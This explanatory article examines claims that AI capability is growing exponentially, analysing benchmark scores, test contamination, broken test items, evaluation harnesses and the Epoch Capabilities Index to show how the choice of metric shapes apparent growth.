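# Is AI capability growing exponentially? The evidence since GPT-3.5 and the claimed productivity gap with humans

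## The claim and what it would take to test it

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of the public first encountered them in late 2022, when OpenAI, an American AI company, launched ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series. The models have improved quickly since, and researchers, company heads and journalists often call the improvement exponential. Many add that AI has a growing productivity lead over human workers, or that the trend will lead within a few years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work.

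Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On a benchmark of 200 exam questions worth one point each, for example, a model that answers 150 correctly scores 75%. The model with the best score at a given date is the frontier model. Claims of exponential progress are nearly always about frontier models, not the cheaper and weaker models that many people use.

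### From GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. A year later, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of *Situational Awareness*, that this one step often raised scores on school and college exams from well below the median human to the top of the human range. No model beat GPT-4 for about a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The second-longest lead on that index, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

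| Date | Model | Developer | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | OpenAI | First chatbot with a mass public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Led the ECI for about a year |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Took the lead from GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | OpenAI | First reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering |
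| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Full version |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Reasoning model |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Reasoning model |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Successor to GPT-4 in name |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Raised alarm about cybersecurity |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol; Neon and Hydrogen | Anthropic; OpenAI; Google | |

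In *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he called Astra the latest frontier model but complained that it had become less useful in many ways, and said he was still working mostly with the older Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but it shows how the best-scoring model may not be the most useful.

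### The claim in its strong form

Some of the boldest numbers come from outside computer science. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues for an economics without growth as a goal, and the speed of AI progress is one of its premises. The paper uses a quantity that doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That rate multiplies the quantity by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year, which the paper describes as AI systems becoming over three times more capable annually. Ten doublings take just under six years and multiply the quantity by 1,024, hence the paper's "over 1000 times" within six years. If the trend continued to 2030, the quantity would be roughly 5,000 times its value for GPT-4 and 200 times its value for GPT-5.

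The arithmetic is correct, but the word "capable" is a problem because the quantity that doubled is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability (80% here). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produced the data, and The Indian Express notes that its tasks cover only programming and AI research. O'Neill and colleagues call this quantity task difficulty and then, in the next paragraph, capability. They also concede that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks, which is a major limitation on the figure of 5,000.

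Aschenbrenner's essay is the best-known earlier version of the claim. He counted orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The computing power used to train frontier models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. He expected further gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks. He compared GPT-2 in 2019 to a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 to a smart high-schooler, expected another jump of that size by 2027, and called AGI by then "strikingly plausible". He wrote that this only required believing in straight lines on a graph, but the lines on his graph show inputs, namely computing power and efficiency. To get from inputs to abilities, he relied on the comparison with schoolchildren, which he himself called difficult and flawed.

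Heads of AI companies make similar claims with fewer numbers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if "the exponential" continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, though he added that this was not certain. He calls this "powerful AI" and describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he based this expectation on scaling laws, the observed relationships between the computing power used in training and a model's performance. He wrote that these laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power increases. Taken literally, this relates capability to computing power, not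 time, so a forecast of dates also requires an estimate of how fast companies can build data centres.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reported drastically faster progress since the summer, mainly because AI had begun to help build AI. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in December that progress had accelerated sharply during the year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). Amodei and Altman see models before the public does, but they also run companies whose value depends on people expecting rapid progress. Nobody can check their statements as they stand, because none of them specifies which quantity is growing.

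### Exponential growth and its lookalikes

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. With a starting value x₀ and a doubling time T, its value after time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T).

If models can complete one-hour tasks today and the doubling time T is seven months, they will complete two-hour tasks after seven months, four-hour tasks after fourteen and eight-hour tasks after twenty-one. Under linear growth, task length would increase by the same amount every seven months, from one hour to two, then three, then four.

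On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and linear growth as a curve that flattens. Charts of AI progress often use this axis for that reason, so readers need the axis labels to tell whether a straight line shows exponential or linear growth.

Growth is exponential if its doubling time stays the same, even if it is slow. Money in a bank at 2% interest grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years. The speedup that Amodei and Altman have in mind requires the doubling time to shrink, which makes growth faster than exponential. The Indian Express describes METR's time horizon this way, with a doubling every seven months at first and every three to four months among more recent models.

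The logistic curve, or S-curve, is the most troublesome of the curves that resemble an exponential. It rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100, the starting value is 1, and the odds (the part achieved divided by the part still missing) double at each step, the values run 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. Anyone who sees only the first four will report a doubling at each step, and will be nearly right. Growth stops speeding up at the inflection point, which is 50 here, but the early values give very little indication of where that point lies.

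Percentage scores cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot keep growing exponentially. Aschenbrenner reports that the best score on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school competitions, rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% by mid-2022. Another tenfold increase would have been impossible because it would have required a score of 500%.

### What kind of scale

Whether something grows exponentially also depends on the kind of scale used to measure it. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so the first two places in a race are the same whether the winner finished a second or an hour ahead. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10°C to 20°C is the same as from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that four hours is twice as long as two.

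Saying that a model is "three times more capable" requires a ratio scale, and saying that capability rises "fourteen points a year" requires at least an interval scale. With an ordinal scale, the question of exponential growth has no answer. Suppose a test can only rank four successive models. One researcher labels them 1, 2, 3, 4 and finds linear growth, while another labels them 2, 4, 8, 16 and finds exponential growth. Both sets of labels fit the ranking equally well.

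Epoch AI finds that the frontier score on its index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models of September 2024. METR's time horizon multiplied over much of the same period. Both findings can be true, because adding a fixed amount on one scale can correspond to multiplying by a fixed factor on another.

O'Neill and colleagues give an even starker example, though they don't remark on it. If AI in 2030 will be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, then GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But they also cite a framework that scores AI across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%, making GPT-5 about twice as good. Hours are a true ratio scale for the length of tasks, but they may not be one for capability.

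### Three claims that can come apart

The strong form combines a growth claim (some measure of AI capability grows exponentially), a productivity claim (AI's output increasingly exceeds that of humans) and an AGI claim (the trend leads to AGI by a predictable date). People tend to argue for all three with the same chart, but each could be true even if the others were false.

The growth claim could be true without output rising or AGI arriving. The length of programming task a model can handle could double every seven months for years, but output would not rise if checking the model's work took people as long as doing it themselves. And if the model never learned to keep track of a client's wishes over several months, it would still not be AGI.

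The productivity claim can also hold on its own. Pocket calculators have outdone people at arithmetic for half a century without becoming general. A machine can also pull away from people without exponential growth. If a person produces 100 units a day and a machine's daily output rises from 100 to 120 to 140, the machine's lead grows linearly.

AGI could arrive without exponential growth, either through one unexpected discovery after years of flat scores or at the end of a steady, predictable linear climb. It could also cost so much to run that human workers remain cheaper for most jobs, in which case productivity would hardly change. For this sort of reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a large expert survey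 in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task is 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour.

Exponential growth alone does not give a date for AGI either, because the date also depends on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. If task length doubles every seven months, a forecaster who sets the required length too low by a factor of ten will predict AGI 23 months too early, which is tolerable. An error of a factor of a thousand makes the forecast almost six years too early. Both figures assume that task length is the right measure and that the doubling time stays constant.

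### What "productivity gap" can mean

Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour of work or per dollar. People use "productivity gap" for at least three comparisons, and a study of one provides little evidence about the others.

Most people compare AI working alone with a human doing the same job. METR's time horizon is the well-known measure closest to this, but it measures whether the AI finishes a task that takes a person a certain time, not how much either produces in a week.

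Economists more often compare a person who has AI with a person who does not, and researchers call the difference uplift. METR measured uplift in a randomised trial in 2025. The Indian Express reports that software developers in the trial believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR's follow-up in 2026 estimated that the real effect was probably a speedup of about 20%. METR therefore found uplift that was first negative and then modest, while its own chart shows task length doubling every few months. These findings are compatible because they measure different things.

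The remaining comparison is between what AI can do and what firms get from it. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a company's customer letters, but the company lets it answer only 10%. If a better model could answer 80% and the company changes nothing, the gap widens from 50 points to 70 while the company's output stays the same. A gap that widens this way is evidence against the idea that work speeds up as models improve, though people could easily cite it as evidence for that idea.

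Progress in AI also widens the gap with humans only once AI is better than a person at the job. Until then, it narrows the gap. If a lawyer drafts ten contracts a week and successive AI models draft 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of equal quality, AI output grows exponentially throughout. But the lawyer's lead shrinks from eight contracts to six and then two, before the fourth model leads by six and the fifth by 22.

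The crossing also comes at a different time for each kind of work. O'Neill and colleagues describe current models as strong in reading, writing and mathematics and weak in long-term memory and speed. Amodei's "domain after domain" refers to these crossings, so even if he is right, the gap has begun to widen only in domains where the crossing has already happened. Human output can also rise. The lawyer may start using the 8-contract model herself, and anyone who still measures AI against her old ten contracts a week will then overestimate the gap.

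## Scores on fixed tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on many exams written for people. The result that drew the most attention came from a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile and GPT-4 around the 90th, so AI seemed to have gone from outscoring about 10% of candidates to about 90% in one model generation.

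Raw scores rose much less than percentile ranks. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, found that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reports that GPT-4 answered 75% correctly, compared with a human average of 68%. The gain of about 25 percentage points raised the percentile rank by 80 points because many human candidates score between the two models.

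A percentile also depends on who else sat the exam. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traces the 90th percentile to charts for the February sitting in Illinois, where most candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, the 62nd among first-time takers, and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 ranked around the 15th percentile of those who passed. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject this conclusion. But Martínez's main point doesn't depend on GPT-4 having scored lower than they said, because 298 points gives a different percentile in each group of candidates.

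The bar exam was also an outlier. GPT-4 gained 36 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the verbal part of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and none on the writing part. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects from genetics to international law, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 86.4%. These scores are evidence of a large improvement in a short time, but scores from two models aren't enough to determine whether it was exponential.

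### How long hard tests lasted

Benchmark makers responded with harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam covers as wide a range of subjects as MMLU, with harder questions. In SWE-bench, a model must change the code of open-source software to resolve real bug reports and feature requests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The ARC-AGI series, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, uses abstract puzzles that need little prior knowledge. Its third version consists of small games whose rules the player must discover.

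| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Changes and known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | About 6.5% of questions contain errors |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (o3-mini, early 2025) | 44.7% (Gemini 3.1, April 2026) | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later | About 30% of tasks broken |
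| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Near zero (spring 2025) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Both scores use the standard test software |

The figures for MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except those for GPT-4.1's predecessors, which come from OpenAI's report. For ARC-AGI-2, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described the models of spring 2025 as almost completely unable to solve puzzles that people often solve in a few minutes. Google itself reported the later score. The FrontierMath record comes from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Its article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6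 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen") also reported that Astra had solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

Few of these tests have a human score to compare with the model's. Human programmers resolved every issue in SWE-bench, but each worked on a project they knew, so this doesn't give an average human score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days. No mathematician specializes in every branch the problems cover.

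ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, but the human score depends on how it is measured. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. But a model's score also depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on that measure. OpenAI based the estimate on ARC Prize's gameplay logs while arguing that its own models had been underrated, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is about right, an ordinary person scores far below the 100% usually quoted for humans.

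### What a ceiling does to a growth curve

Percentage scores can't exceed 100%, so their growth must eventually slow. The score on Humanity's Last Exam was 44.7% in April 2026, so it can double only once more.

Scores also tend to rise slowly at first. A model that can't yet do the easiest problems stays near zero, or near the guessing rate, even as it improves. Scores climb quickly once models can handle problems of the most common difficulty, and flatten when only the hardest or faulty ones remain. MMLU scores went through all three stages. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the later scores were 43.9%, 70.0%, 86.4%, 88.7% and 90.2%. Lee puts the practical ceiling at about 93% because of the faulty questions. Much of this S-curve comes from the mix of questions, and it would appear even if ability rose at a steady rate.

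One way around the ceiling is to convert the share solved, p, into odds:

odds = p / (1 − p).

Converting a test score to odds, the share of answers that are right divided by the share that are wrong, removes the 100% ceiling, so the figure can keep doubling. The best FrontierMath Tier 4 score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, which is roughly a 20-fold increase as a percentage and an 800-fold increase in odds.

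| Quantity | July 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved | 5% | 97.6% | About 20 times higher |
| Share missed | 95% | 2.4% | About 40 times lower |
| Odds of solving | 0.053 | 41 | About 770 times higher |

If the share solved grew exponentially over those 14 months, it doubled about every 3.3 months. If the odds grew exponentially, they doubled about every month and a half. If growth was linear, the score rose by 6.6 points a month. All three descriptions fit the same two numbers. Odds grow by a constant factor along a logistic curve, so they are a reasonable choice for someone who already believes that progress follows one, but choosing them builds that belief into the result.

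When scores are near 100%, a single problem can also change the odds greatly. The corrected Tier 4 set has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means 40 solved and one missed. The 770-fold rise in odds would have been about 370-fold with two missed and infinite with none missed.

The two scores also come from different versions of the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the full collection. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven.

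The correction to the benchmark matters for the shape of the curve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro on the old version. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. It also said Epoch AI had found that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar.

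Some of the rise from 38% to 88% must therefore come from the correction. If models could earn no credit on any of the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old set would have been about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would amount to about 60% of the sound problems. That assumption is extreme, but under it the rise is from about 60% to 88%, which is closer to steady progress than to a sudden jump.

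### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

A similar problem had already come up in the debate about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have but smaller ones lack, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In several of the paper's examples, including arithmetic, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. The charts plotted performance against computing power rather than time, but people often cited them as evidence that AI progress comes in unpredictable leaps.

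Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the leaps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. Gradual improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, most of the jump disappeared.

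In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted models' results against how well they predict text instead of against their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level and then improved, even with scoring rules that gave partial credit. So giving partial credit removes many of the jumps, but probably not all.

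The smooth curve from gradual scoring is more helpful for forecasting because it gives some warning. But all-or-nothing scoring may better reflect the value of the work, since a bank, for example, has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten.

### Memorised answers and broken questions

Models learn from internet text that can include the test questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams in 2023, it searched the training data for the questions, rescored the model without those it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. Such a search can miss a question that is worded differently in the training data.

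The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in August 2024 after experts removed faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test. All three could reproduce details of some problems or of the human programmers' fixes. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the task and the exact change to the code.

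OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In most of the faulty problems, the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

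That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If none of them were solvable, a model that hadn't seen the solutions could score at most about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. Contamination therefore makes the distortion from faulty problems worse near the maximum score, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

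OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. But the best score had reached 80.3%, so models must have been passing at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible because some faults make a task easier. For instance, if the tests check only part of a requested feature, an incomplete solution passes. Since faulty tasks can either raise or lower a score, adding a few points can't correct the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

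Contamination doesn't explain every high score, though. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from that access, they should have done better on the 28. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the other 20. The samples are small, but the results don't support the suspicion that the record came from memorised answers.

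### The software around the model

On ARC-AGI-3, scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes a model the task, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its notes and a list of moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model itself.

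GPT-6 Astra widened the gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. With those features but reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the standard harness at full effort.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies and believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. OpenAI replies that its own settings are closer to how customers use the model. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. But measuring a trend over time requires the same harness throughout. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 7.8% for Sol with 99.9% for Astra used a different harness for each model, and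 acknowledges that TNW had printed it too. On the standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem, because they kept reaching the old limit. Epoch AI reran some recent models under the new limit, but part of any improvement over older scores may come from the change.

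OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may one day say AGI was created around the time of this model. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

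### Tests built to be failed

Benchmark makers want tests that current models fail, since a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. Nearly every new benchmark therefore starts with scores close to zero and plenty of room for a steep rise. A collection of charts of these scores will look like a series of breakthroughs, even if the models improve at a constant rate. Conversely, a low score on a new test may show only that its makers succeeded in finding questions that current models fail.

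The latest example is *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom. They chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still unresolved in August 2026, partly for their difficulty, and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Nobody could have leaked the answers, because none existed when the problems were chosen. GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed another mathematics test, but its scores on the two tests don't show how much harder this one is.

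Replacing a test therefore interrupts the record of scores, and the separate S-curves don't form a long-term trend. Measuring one requires a scale that carries over from one test to the next, which Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon are meant to provide.

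## Indices that combine many tests

Researchers can put two tests on the same scale if some models have taken both. If a model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the difference helps estimate how much harder the new test is. Researchers can then compare a model that took only the new test with an older one that took only the old test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for dozens of benchmarks at once.

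*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the research. Epoch AI runs the public index independently and says it includes 41 benchmarks.

### How scores become one number

The method resembles item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test items from the same results. Exam boards apply it to individual questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks, because question-by-question results are often unavailable. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

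score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a steep slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability.

Suppose two models take two tests:

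| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds undoes σ. The scores become 1 and 2 on the easy test, and −2 and 0 on the hard one.

The scale does not yet have a fixed zero or unit, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If we give the easy test those values here, Model A has an ability of 1 and Model B an ability of 2. For the hard test, α(1 − D) = −2 and α(2 − D) = 0, so its difficulty D is 2 and its slope α is 2.

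Suppose Model C comes out a year later, takes only the hard test and scores 88%. Its log odds are 2, so 2(C − 2) = 2 and its ability is 3. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy test.

This toy example has four scores and four unknowns, so the formula fits perfectly. The real data has 1,324 scores and about 250 unknowns, and no set of values reproduces every score. A computer looks for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power.

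For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, a scale it calls arbitrary. If Model A were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Model B were GPT-5, Model C would get 170. One unit on the paper's original scale is about 24 ECI points.

Because the fit uses all the data together, adding a benchmark can change the scores of older models. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

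### What one number leaves out

The formula assumes that a single ability determines a model's score on every test. This works fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics and named it "Claudiness".

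The models of late 2026 also have different strengths. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on a coding benchmark, while Carbon leads by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of business workflows. A model's rank on an index therefore depends partly on how many coding tests the index includes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

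The index also has the same problems as its tests, including broken questions and models trained to do well on those tests. Companies may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards.

### The record since GPT-3.5

| Model | Release | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
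| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144–149 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 152–158 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

All the scores except GPT-6 Astra's come from the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which dates GPT-3.5 to eight months before ChatGPT. The table omits Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after GPT-6 Astra.

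The early scores are so uncertain that the intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap, although few people who used both would doubt that GPT-4 was better. The public index normally leaves out models from before 2023. A reader commenting on the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, objected that this made it hard to judge how well the method would work once today's tests saturate.

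Epoch AI added back some older models to study whether progress had sped up. It started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend and choosing the one with the smallest errors, which was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of 85% (Epoch AI's headline rounds this to 90%).

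A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, the straight line scored better in about 10% of them on one criterion and 20% on the other. A similar analysis of the full dataset gave estimates of the speedup ranging from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

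Ho and colleagues had found a similar bend, also in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This narrowly missed their threshold of 2 for an acceleration. When they ran their detection method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The bend is probably real, but its size is much less certain than "90%" suggests. Epoch AI also did not test whether a smooth curve would fit better than two straight lines.

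Later data show that the faster pace has lasted. The record rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. That is within the range of 13 to 18 points a year that Epoch AI had estimated for the period after the first acceleration, so there was no clear second acceleration in the index by September 2026. Epoch AI gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, but only 6 points a year for models that don't use step-by-step reasoning.

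### What a straight line on the index means

According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. More precisely, the formula implies that each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. If the index rises at a steady rate, the odds of success therefore grow exponentially, at a different rate for each benchmark.

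For example, in Epoch AI's benchmark data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and scores 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and scores 19%. GPT-5 mini's ECI is 3.2 points higher, and its odds of solving a problem are 2.7 times as high. If that relationship held, a gain of ten points would multiply the odds by about 23.

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes the index as designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities, which is true only in the sense that equal steps on the index multiply the odds of success by the same factor. The formula contains no dates, so the record score could have risen along any curve or stopped rising.

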